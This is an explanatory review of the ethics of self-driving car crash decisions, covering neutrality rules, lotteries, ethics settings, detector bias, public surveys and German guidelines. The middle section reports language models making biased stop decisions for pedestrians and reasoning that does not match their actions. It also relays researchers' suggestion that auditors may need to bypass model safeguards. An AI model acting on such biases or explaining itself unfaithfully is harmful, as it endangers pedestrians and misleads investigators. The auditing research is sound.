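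This is a good reply to anyone who thinks staying in lane amounts to doing nothing. It is weaker against D'Amato and colleagues, who want cars to stay in lane because a bystander has a right not to have someone else's danger moved onto them. That right would hold even if the programmer's choice was fully deliberate. But a developer who relies on it has taken a moral position, and so is not neutral in the sense of having no moral position.

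A fixed manoeuvre also applies only in the last second or so before a collision. Krügel, who studies the ethics of risk, argues that automated cars distribute risk in regular traffic too, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions this raises. For example, a car has to pass cyclists at some distance, and a braking rule doesn't set that distance.

### Drawing lots

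A car could use a random number generator to choose whom to put in danger. Such a lottery treats people equally in one clear sense, because nobody's traits or position affects their chances. The table applies lotteries to the earlier example of 100 emergencies. In each emergency, three people are on one path and one is on the other, and the car kills everyone on the path it takes.

| Rule | Risk of death in a group of three | Risk of death for someone alone | Expected deaths |
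| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep course (half the time towards the three) | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 25% | 75% | 150 |
| Always spare the larger group | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Here tossing a coin adds nothing to the luck that already determined where the car was heading. It would make a difference if cars usually headed towards one kind of person, such as pedestrians. A weighted lottery gives the larger group a better chance of being spared and still gives the person who is alone some chance, but it results in 50 more deaths than always sparing the larger group.

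A fair lottery is hard to build. If eight of a planner's ten candidate paths would hit a cyclist and two would hit a pedestrian, a random choice among paths gives the cyclist an 80% chance of being hit. To avoid this, developers would have to group the paths by the person they endanger. They would also have to decide when two risks are close enough to justify a lottery. A random choice seems reasonable when the expected harms are 0.30 and 0.31 but reckless when they are 0.30 and 0.60, and any cut-off between those cases is a moral judgment.

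CNPEN's *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), an opinion from France's national committee on digital ethics, lists random behaviour as one possible response to dilemmas. Others include separate lanes for automated cars, explicit rules in legislation, and software that doesn't treat dilemmas as a special case. The committee recommends none of them. The committee suggests that randomness would break the causal chain leading to harm, so that people would stop projecting morality onto the car. This is unconvincing, because the developer would have chosen to make the car act randomly, and the car would still hit someone by following its program. Investigators would also struggle to reconstruct the crash unless the car recorded the result of the random choice.

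Luo and Mei (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, call random choice between lives irresponsible and contrary to reason, but they accept it, as Leben does, when the options are exactly equal. Random choice is hard to fault as a tie-breaker, since no other choice would have done less harm.

### Letting the owner decide

Contissa and colleagues imagine a car with an "ethical knob" that its passenger can turn to one of three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it does the reverse. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally and the car minimises deaths. If the choice is only between people outside the car, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

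Real crashes are uncertain, so a more refined knob would set how much the passenger's life weighs relative to other people's. In one example from Contissa and colleagues, the passenger counts for 0.6 and a person outside for 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the person outside. Each option's score is the weight multiplied by the chance of death, and the car chooses the lower score. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves even though its setting slightly favours the passenger. If the person outside had a 70% chance of dying, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course. With equal weights, it would swerve in both cases. In this example, the setting leads to a different outcome from equal weights only if the other person's chance of dying is between 50% and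 75%.

The knob also shifts legal responsibility. A passenger who set it might be able to use the legal excuse for people who harm others to save themselves, which may not be available to a programmer. The passenger could still owe compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for the egoistic setting.

Letting customers choose the car's ethical settings makes the developer neutral between their moral views. It does nothing for pedestrians, who have no settings to choose. It also fits robotaxis poorly, because a company owns the car and the passenger changes with each trip.

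The best-known objection, from the philosophers Gogoll and Müller, is that free choice leaves everybody worse off. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice produces a result that nobody wants. Bracanović sets out their argument at length in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. The table uses invented figures to show one traveller's risk of dying in a driving dilemma, in deaths per ten million people a year.

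| | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traveller chooses impartial | 20 | 40 |
| Traveller chooses selfish | 10 | 30 |

Whatever others do, the selfish setting lowers the traveller's own risk by 10. If everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 30 instead of 20. Even people who began with the impartial setting would eventually notice that others were taking advantage of them and switch. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

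The argument is strong for people who are passengers about as often as they are pedestrians. People who never ride in such cars have a simpler complaint, since selfish settings raise their risk and give them nothing in return. Higher insurance premiums could discourage the selfish setting, but rich owners could then pay to move danger onto others. CNPEN would let users choose only among certified driving modes, which would still allow a knob but let regulators limit its settings.

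Luo and Mei also want a government standard and believe that scholars are converging on one. Bracanović rejects both selfish and compulsory settings. He objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means to the passenger's survival, and that a compulsory one uses whoever dies merely as a means to saving the greater number. He argues that it would make no difference if a committee of human experts could freeze time and decide each case. He also compares compulsory settings with killing a healthy patient for the organs, as in Thomson's surgeon case. Even people who care only about good consequences usually reject such a killing, because it would make everyone afraid of hospitals.

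The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon needs the victim's organs, whereas a car that steers towards one person to miss three would save the three just as well if that path were empty. Steering towards her may wrong her, but it doesn't use her as a means. How afraid people would become also depends on how often they expect such crashes. Bracanović prefers cars with no rules for choosing one life over another. But such a car still has to move somehow, so its developer needs a fixed manoeuvre, a lottery or some other way to determine what it does.

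### Learning from human drivers

That source could be recordings of people driving. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a path. Newer vision-language-action models add a language model that can interpret the scene in words. Engineers don't have to rank people, and other road users may find the car easier to anticipate because it drives somewhat like a person.

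Some developers have reached this form of neutrality without aiming for it. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that many driving systems trained by trial and error include rewards for safety but largely lack explicit ethical reasoning.

Human drivers are a poor model of neutrality. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. Software that copied those drivers perfectly would also make Black pedestrians wait longer.

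Yoldas and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models have similar biases, because some researchers now use such models to guide driving decisions. They prepared 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added details such as the pedestrian's gender, religion or disability, kept everything else the same, and asked the model whether the car should stop.

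The results varied widely between models. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female. When the text called the pedestrian paralysed, Qwen-3 stopped in about 10% of scenes. The apparent contradiction of a paralysed person crossing on foot may explain part of that figure, but stopping would still have been the safe response. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of scenes when the pedestrian was called paralysed and in at least 99.6% for every other disability label. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences were not statistically significant.

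For models that interpret images, the researchers could not find photographs that were identical except for the pedestrian, so they compared each model's decisions with its own labels for the pedestrian. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it labelled "fair white" and for none of those it labelled as having very dark skin. Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35% of the people it labelled as women and 28% of those it labelled as men. This test is less reliable, because the scenes also differed in other ways. The low percentages are still alarming, because they cover only scenes in which the same model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop.

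*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that different types of model also had different, relatively stable preferences in ethical dilemmas. A developer who replaced one underlying model with another could therefore change who is put at risk without writing any moral rule. None of these tests covers a car on the road, where other software may override the model.

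### Inspecting a learned system

Asking such a system to explain itself may not reveal what it has learned. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, lists ease of interpretation as an advantage of these models, but it also lists matching their verbal reasoning to their control of the car as an unsolved problem.

In *DriveAction* (2025), a set of driving tests, GPT-4.1 chose the right action with high accuracy in navigation cases, although it did less well on questions about the images and instructions. In cases about driving efficiently, it answered those questions well but could still choose the wrong action. A good description of the scene is therefore weak evidence that the system will act on it, and a sensible explanation after a crash may not give the real cause.

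Changing one detail and comparing the decisions, as Yoldas and colleagues did, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the system's description of itself. But safeguards meant to protect people can interfere with this kind of test. GPT-4o refused to guess the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs, so the researchers had to leave it out of the image test. They suggest that auditors may need to bypass such safeguards.

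The researchers also propose filtering out personal details before the software chooses a manoeuvre. This could help in systems where one model describes the scene and another decides what to do. When the researchers used a model to describe 3,346 images, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked. On average, models also stopped more often when they had no such information, so filtering might make the car fairer and more cautious. The researchers did not test this remedy, and it would be much harder to apply to a single network that turns images directly into steering.

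### Whether traffic law and safety are enough

Li Dashan (2023) argues in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* that a car only needs to be an expert driver, which means stopping at red lights, giving way to pedestrians and ambulances, and driving safely, efficiently and comfortably. He calls software that does this first-order. Higher-order software has a moral theory built in, such as utilitarianism or Leben's Rawlsian rule, and he considers it unnecessary and unworkable.

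He compares the car to a cleaning robot that must move a bucket of water to clean the floor but may spill it. The sensible solution is to make the robot handle buckets gently, not to teach it to weigh one mess against another. He treats the tunnel case the same way. Signs about a kilometre before a motorway tunnel tell drivers to slow down, so a car that arrives too fast to stop has failed at ordinary driving.

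Li also argues that developers who tried anyway would struggle to define the moment when a moral rule should take over. He adds that philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what the rule should be, and that a majority vote is a poor way to settle questions of life and death. In his view, the company that supplied the rule would carry a kind of "original sin", because its software would be a direct cause of any resulting deaths. He replies to the worry that a car without a moral theory would choose at random by saying that human drivers do the same in an emergency.

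Luo and Mei answer that people forgive randomness in a frightened driver, who must also take responsibility for it afterwards, but expect more of a machine whose main selling point is that it makes driving safer and more predictable. They also argue that better sensors cannot prevent every crash, and that not deciding is a choice someone made in advance. Responsibility shifts towards the manufacturer as cars become more automated, whether or not the software contains a moral theory. If the public or the government set the rule, suppliers would not be to blame for it.

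They are probably right that Li's distinction does not hold. Li himself finds both first-order and higher-order elements in Davnall's braking rule. He also suggests that, to save computing power, cars' recognition software could give pedestrians more weight on busy streets and less on motorways. He counts this as ordinary expertise, but it would put someone who gets out of a broken-down car on a motorway at greater risk.

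Luo and Mei's own proposal is less convincing. They rank four principles:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life.
2. People who obey traffic law have priority over those who don't.
3. The car should do the least harm.
4. The car should not change its route.

The car would use each principle only if the ones above it did not decide the case. If three children ran out against a red light and the car could avoid them only by hitting one adult who was crossing lawfully, it would hit the children. Luo and Mei think that this is fair to the innocent and encourages people to obey the law. But small children hardly respond to such incentives, and death is a grossly excessive penalty for crossing at the wrong time. Luo and Mei also expect wide discussion to resolve disagreements about the rules. That seems optimistic, so Li's point about centuries of dispute still applies.

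### Neutral reasons and unequal outcomes

If not deciding is also a choice, a more general objection is that no design is neutral, because every default has predictable victims. Developers can often predict what kind of person will be hurt in a crash, even though nobody can name that person beforehand. Braking in lane endangers whoever is in front, and a coin toss denies members of larger groups the protection they would get if the car were designed to save the most lives.

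Defenders can reply that neutrality concerns the reasons for a choice. A design is neutral in its reasons if nobody's safety counts for more or less because of who they are, and neutral in its outcomes if the risk falls equally on different groups. A pedestrian signal that gives everyone 20 seconds to cross is neutral in its reasons but not in its outcomes, because slow walkers may still be in the road when it changes. The objection shows that equal outcomes are rare, but a rule with unequal effects can still be neutral in its reasons.

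The reason for a collision matters to the people at risk. A woman hit because the car was already heading towards her has suffered a misfortune, and perhaps negligence. If the car hit her because its software was designed to favour younger people, she has also been insulted.

But neutral reasons for adopting a rule don't justify keeping it indefinitely. Once the city learns that slow walkers are being caught in the road, it needs a good reason to keep the signal at 20 seconds. The same applies to a developer who knows that a default mostly injures one group. One useful test is whether the developer would keep the default if passengers suffered the same harm instead. If not, the decision to keep it was partial, even if the rule doesn't mention any particular group.

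The reply also requires somebody to know the reasons. A developer can list the terms in a cost function and show that age is not among them, but nobody can do this for a network that learned from millions of hours of driving. Outsiders therefore have to judge the network mainly by how it treats different people.

### When the software misses some people

Even a planner with neutral rules cannot protect someone the detection software has missed. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (August 2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors used in research. Their accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children and just over 7.5% higher for lighter-skinned than for darker-skinned people.

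The figure for skin tone disappeared when the researchers revised their study. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, give these average shares of pedestrians that the detectors missed:

| Groups compared | Missed |
| --- | --- |
| Children and adults | 43.9% and 23.8% |
| Women and men by day | 17.3% and 17.2% |
| Women and men at night | 36.6% and 33.2% |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people | 29.7% and 30.2% |

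In the revised results, the detectors missed darker-skinned people very slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap for children remained and was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection, although the images contained only 591 children compared with 19,524 adults. Li and colleagues think the gap may be due to children's size, since smaller figures give a detector less visual information.

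If size is the cause, a car will tend to detect children later than adults. Suppose a detector can pick up a person only once they reach a certain height in the image, and a 1.7 m adult reaches it at 40 m. A 1.1 m child would reach it at about 26 m. On the slippery road in the earlier stopping-distance table, a car at 50 km/h needs 28.3 m to stop, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at about 16 km/h, even though the software has no rule about age.

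Posture also seems to affect how well detectors recognise pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse with people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight, or appeared from the side. They also missed more people whose lower body was hidden. This is worrying because a car usually sees people from the side when they cross in front of it, and parked cars often hide their legs.

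The choice of detector made a large difference. At the same confidence threshold, ALFNet missed 44% of pedestrians and Cascade R-CNN missed 8%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest bias for every attribute that Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined. But good average accuracy doesn't guarantee equal protection. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a detector of the same type missed 5% of adults and 27% of children.

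These studies used single photographs, but a car receives a stream of images and may also have radar and laser rangefinders. Jie Zhang, one of the King's researchers, is "quite sure" that manufacturers have the same problem because they usually build on the same open-source software. That inference is uncertain, since manufacturers don't publish the details.

To find out whether a car protects children and adults equally, developers would have to test it separately with each group, which means labelling people by age. Li and colleagues did this by hand for more than 20,000 pedestrians. Developers who want equal protection therefore have to record characteristics during testing that the car should ignore when it compares people at risk.

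### Whether more room means more value

The conflict with neutrality seems greater when a car deliberately takes more care around some people, as the European experts' Recommendation 5 may require it to do around cyclists. Bonnefon and colleagues deny that this extra care means valuing cyclists' safety more.

An invented example supports them. A car passes between a cyclist on its right and another car on its left, and must divide the free space between them. A collision would cause harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and 0.05 to the other driver. The last three rows give the expected harm per 100,000 such manoeuvres.

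| | Equal space | More for the cyclist | Still more for the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.015% |
| Chance of hitting the other car | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| Harm to the cyclist | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Harm to the other driver | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Total harm | 26 | 15 | 16 |

A planner that counts everyone's injuries equally chooses the middle column. It gives the cyclist more room only because a collision would hurt the cyclist more. The same reasoning can justify extra care near a wheelchair user who can't move away quickly, or a blind person who may not hear a quiet electric car. Bonnefon and colleagues mention both groups, but add that such measures make sense only if the car can reliably detect the people they are meant to protect.

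Moving from the middle column to the last one is different, because it reduces the cyclist's harm by 3 units but adds 4 to the driver's. A developer who does this gives extra weight either to the cyclist or to equality between the two. Recommendation 5 might call for it, since it aims to reduce disparities between groups as well as total harm.

The experts' limit on total harm to other groups only rules out an increase from today's level, so it is too loose to protect those groups' safety gains if automated cars are much safer than human drivers. In the earlier example of a positive balance of risks, automated cars cut injuries to people in cars from 300 to 100. A developer could let that number rise back towards 300 to spare a handful of cyclists and still respect the limit. Bonnefon and colleagues surely don't intend their limit to allow this.

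In an unavoidable crash, the distinction between giving cyclists more room and valuing their injuries more holds as long as the expected injuries differ. If the self-driving car must hit either a cyclist, with an expected harm of 0.6, or another car, with an expected harm of 0.05, equal weights are enough to spare the cyclist. But if the other car is small and would be struck on its door, the expected harm might be 0.3 on either path, and equal weights would produce a tie. A planner that still corrects for the dangers cyclists face elsewhere would then hit the driver every time. The driver could fairly complain that the software gave the same injury less weight when it was theirs, and would take little comfort in hearing that this made up for inequalities on other roads.

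Developers could avoid this by applying the correction only to speed and spacing, and scoring unavoidable collisions with equal weights. The software would then have to detect when a dilemma begins, which Bonnefon and colleagues admit is hard to pinpoint. If it switched to equal weights too early, the cyclist would lose the extra room while that room could still prevent the crash.

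## What people say self-driving cars should do

Developers who have to choose between protecting passengers, minimising harm and ignoring who people are could ask the public what it wants. Psychologists have been asking people about these choices since 2015. People answer some questions fairly consistently, such as whether a car should save the larger group, but their answers to others, such as whether it should save the younger person, depend heavily on the wording.

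### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six surveys of US residents recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought that sacrificing the passenger was more moral. In the second, 451 people considered versions with one to 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so most people were considering how many lives would be saved and not simply putting passengers last.

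People were much less willing to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, 259 people imagined being in the car, some of them with a family member. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different crash algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when people considered buying it.

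Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. It has the same structure as Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings. The usual remedy is regulation, but participants' average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

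The researchers conclude that requiring cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a better crash rule saved about 330 lives a year across all US driving. If automated cars cut US road deaths by four fifths, each year of delay would mean about 31,000 more deaths, as many as the rule would prevent in 95 years.

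That conclusion depends on people doing what they said they would. They answered in 2015, when almost nobody could ride in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change. The fall from 59 to 21 may also partly reflect dislike of government regulation in general. People who hail a robotaxi don't have to buy the car, and they may never ask about its crash rule.

### The Moral Machine

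*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest survey, collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website that presents crashes as a kind of game. In each dilemma, a self-driving car will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stays on course or swerves. Each group has one to five characters, such as a baby, a doctor, a homeless person or a dog. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer, and a session has 13 dilemmas.

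The website varied several things at once, including the characters' ages, whether pedestrians were crossing legally and which group the car was heading for. The researchers calculated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. Being younger rather than older raised that chance by 49 percentage points, which means users spared the younger side about three times in four and the older side about one time in four.

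Users most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status, but less strongly. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their users' preferences. Users favoured the young much less in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and more in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. Users from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, users favoured high-status characters more. These correlations between countries don't show what caused the differences.

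Millions of responses make random error tiny but can't correct for who chose to take part. The users were volunteers with internet access and probably an interest in technology. The dilemmas also assumed that the car knew for certain who everyone was and who would die. The researchers say policymakers should not treat the results as decisive.

### How a forced choice can look like a ranking

A more basic problem is that users had to choose one of the groups. Suppose 100 people consider a car that must kill either a man or a woman. Ninety think the car should ignore gender, eight want it to save women and two want it to save men. The table shows what a survey would record.

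| | Save the woman | Save the man | Ignore gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice, and the 90 choose at random | 53 | 47 | not offered |
| Forced choice, and four fifths of the 90 pick the woman | 80 | 20 | not offered |
| Third option available | 8 | 2 | 90 |

In the first row, the choices of the 90 cancel out, and the survey correctly records almost no preference. In the second row, most of them lean the same way, perhaps out of habit or politeness. A click records the direction of a preference but not its strength, so a reluctant tie-break counts as much as a firm conviction that women should come first. When researchers add up the clicks, a slight preference shared by many people looks like strong support for ranking people by gender.

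Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this had happened by surveying 2,352 people in samples designed to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. Half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

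In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions on facts about the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also used people's age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the team answered that their users could have ignored age when choosing. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared, as the preference for women nearly does in the first row of the table. This is true, but those users would have had to ignore age for a whole session, with no way to say that they were doing so.

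Their stronger objection is to the wording. Bigman and Gray's first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. The team suggests that the third option could just as accurately say that the car should kill children and elderly people "indiscriminately", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even then, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. But Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

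The team also had unpublished data from the website. After the 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for gender and fitness was equal treatment, but most users still favoured larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. The one clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

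Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged users from moving it far. Even so, the two teams' results are closer than the exchange suggests. Both found that, when given the option, people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. They disagree mainly about age.

### What equal treatment tells the car to do

A car told to treat two people equally still needs a rule for which way to steer. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore separates impartiality, which only excludes certain reasons, from the rule the car then follows. The researchers gave 102 people a third option that was always a specific rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

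Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules, with 76% choosing it over saving a particular kind of person. Sixty-seven percent chose the random rule when it was available, and 61% chose alternation. This matters for the design of neutral cars because earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people who wanted equality wanted lotteries.

The answers about age also changed. The next table shows how many people chose the impartial option under the three wordings.

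| Impartial option | Between young and old | Between men and women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Treat equally" (2020, first study) | 77% | 98% |
| Decide without considering personal features (2020, second study) | 61% | 93% |
| A specific rule (2025) | 41% | 90% |

As the wording of the option made clearer what the car would do, support for ignoring age fell by almost half, while support for ignoring gender hardly changed. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the samples also differed and the last one was small. Still, many people who like the idea of treating children and old people equally seem to hesitate when it means running over the child. Paulo and colleagues found that 59% wanted to save the young.

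The surveys also rest on the assumption that the car should make the choice. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran experiments with 254 and 269 people and found that participants would rather leave such decisions to a human driver than to AI. That isn't possible in a car without a driver, so some of the resistance to particular crash rules may be resistance to any machine deciding.

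### Virtual driving and uncertain outcomes

People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers on this. One pair of experiments used the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save several people is to push one man to his death. In virtual reality, 70% and 63% of participants pushed him, but only 20% and 10% endorsed doing so in a questionnaire.

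The gap was smaller in the driving experiments. Drivers generally spared larger groups and younger people, and one pair of studies found that seeing the scene in a headset, on a screen or as text made little difference.

People's willingness to sacrifice themselves varied far more. In one experiment with 189 people, about 70% gave up their own virtual lives when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. In another, with 15 people, nobody did. Virtual death does the driver no harm, so even the higher figure is weak evidence of what people would accept in a real car.

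Some of what drivers do in simulators is a mistake rather than a moral choice, and a developer who copied their behaviour would copy the mistakes too. In a study of 32 drivers who had two seconds to react and could not see well, more than a third of those who could have steered onto an empty path failed to avoid five pedestrians.

A few studies used a risk of injury instead of certain death. In four experiments with 681 people, participants became less willing to minimise overall harm as the risk to the driver rose, and more willing when they saw others doing it. The 2016 surveys were about certain death, so they probably overstate how much people would object to a car that exposed a belted passenger to a small risk. The effect of seeing others also suggests that a rule for all cars might be more acceptable than asking each owner to volunteer, although the 2016 participants disliked the government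 imposing one.

Hardly any of this research lets people choose to prevent the crash. The Moral Machine, Bigman and Gray's surveys and the 2025 study on impartiality all begin with a crash the car can no longer avoid. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts one of the 2016 dilemmas to test language models. A car is crossing a bridge at the speed limit when 20 pedestrians appear. The only options are to plunge into the river with the car's two occupants or kill all 20 pedestrians, so no one can answer that the car should brake or should have been driving more slowly.

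In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed ordinary traffic scenes with no lives at stake to 457 professional ethicists, and later to lay people. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed traffic rules and whether there was a collision. Character had the strongest and most consistent effect. The ethicists tended to agree about the scenes even when they favoured different moral theories.

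This is hard to turn into a rule for cars, because software doesn't have the motives a human driver can have, such as rushing an injured passenger to hospital or showing off. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read character into the way a car accelerates, brakes and treats others. If so, a car that pushes into gaps might lose public trust even if it never hits anyone. But participants judged how acceptable the driving was and did not choose between a slower car and a faster one.

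### Which findings have held

The preference for saving more people has held up best across studies. It appears in the 2016 surveys, the Moral Machine, the slider data and most driving-simulator studies. It also seems to hold when people can choose to treat both groups equally, although the published accounts conflict. In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still chose to save the larger number, while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reads the supplementary data the other way round and suspects the book reversed the figures.

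The book is probably right. The Moral Machine team, which had good reason to look closely, says that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether the car should favour people who obey the law. Bigman and Gray also describe only one substantial change in their second study, and it was on this question, where 53.1% wanted to spare law-abiding people even though they could choose equal treatment.

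People seemed to want cars to favour some people over others by gender, fitness or status, but further testing has not supported this. The preference for saving the young appears with some question wordings but not others. In several of the 2016 surveys, people were more likely to approve of a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others than to want to buy one, but these surveys all recruited people in the same way within a six-month period.

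### Whether public opinion should guide the programming

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason to listen to the public, though it doesn't show that the public is right. If people find a crash rule unacceptable, they may refuse to use the cars or share the road with them, and the safety benefits will be lost. A government that decides not to favour children should therefore be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child in a dilemma.

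Paulo and Kirchmair go further. As Hölzer presents their argument, neither philosophers working alone nor a majority of lay people can settle what is right, and rules for a whole society have to make sense to those who live under them. They adopt a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect people's preferences and discard those that result from bias or badly designed questions.
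2. They compare the rest with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism.
3. A policy gains support the more it agrees with both.
4. If the result is unclear, human rights break the tie. Paulo and Kirchmair added this step themselves.

They apply the method to age. The Moral Machine's users favoured the young, but 61% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted equal treatment. A Kantian would forbid ranking people by age, while a utilitarian might favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. The method resolves this disagreement by appeal to the human right to equality, so the car should ignore age.

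Hölzer welcomes the attempt but objects that the method doesn't specify how to weigh public preferences against moral theories. He also doubts that human rights add anything independent, since many moral theories already forbid discrimination. The 2025 results make this worry more pressing. If 59% of people want to save the young, public opinion now leans against ignoring age, but the tie-breaker would presumably still require the car to ignore it, so the surveys seem to make little difference on this question.

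There are good reasons not to let a majority decide such questions alone. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might show racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted to share the road with cars that discriminate by race, and building such cars would be unjust even if they did. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon has explained that the Moral Machine included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to set policy.

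Preferences also differ between countries, and Hölzer asks whether each would need its own version of the software. A car sold in several countries could easily have different settings for speed or following distance, but a car that gave old people less protection after crossing a border would be much harder to defend. Differences in public opinion seem a better reason for local rules when all the options are already acceptable.

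Kirchmair warns that just asking lay people what is right can be misleading. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, who see how to program the cars as a political question, point to a better use for public opinion. They think a community may decide for itself how to rank the goals of its transport system, and that good policy is whatever achieves those goals.

The public would then have a large say, but on different questions. Researchers could ask how much longer a journey people would accept so that cars could pass schools more slowly, or how much extra risk passengers should bear to give cyclists more room. People can answer these questions from their experience as drivers and pedestrians, and the answers would affect almost every trip.

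## What laws and official guidelines require and leave open

Several governments have written rules for how self-driving cars should treat people in danger. Most of these rules combine prevention, harm avoidance and neutrality. Few of them settle whether a car should save the larger group, although surveys have found the most consistent public preference on this question.

### How the German Ethics Commission ordered the principles

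Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission in 2016 to write guidelines for automated driving. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other 13 members included law professors, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and the heads of the German Automobile Club and the federation of consumer organisations. Daimler and Volkswagen each had a senior executive on the Commission. The list of members includes nobody from a group representing pedestrians or cyclists.

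The Commission's rules apply the three principles in order, starting with prevention. Under rule 5, developers should use every technical option to prevent critical situations. The Commission's examples include limits on where a car may drive, warning signals for people at risk and "intelligent" roads. Cars should also drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible.

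If an emergency happens anyway, the priority becomes avoiding harm. Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals before "all other utilitarian considerations", and rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The car must also stay neutral between people when reducing harm, because rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

This sequence avoids many conflicts because the principles mostly apply at different moments. It doesn't settle whether the number of victims counts, because rule 9 is ambiguous and the members never agreed. In rule 8 they wrote that real dilemmas depend on the particular situation, so nobody can program a response that is "ethically unquestionable".

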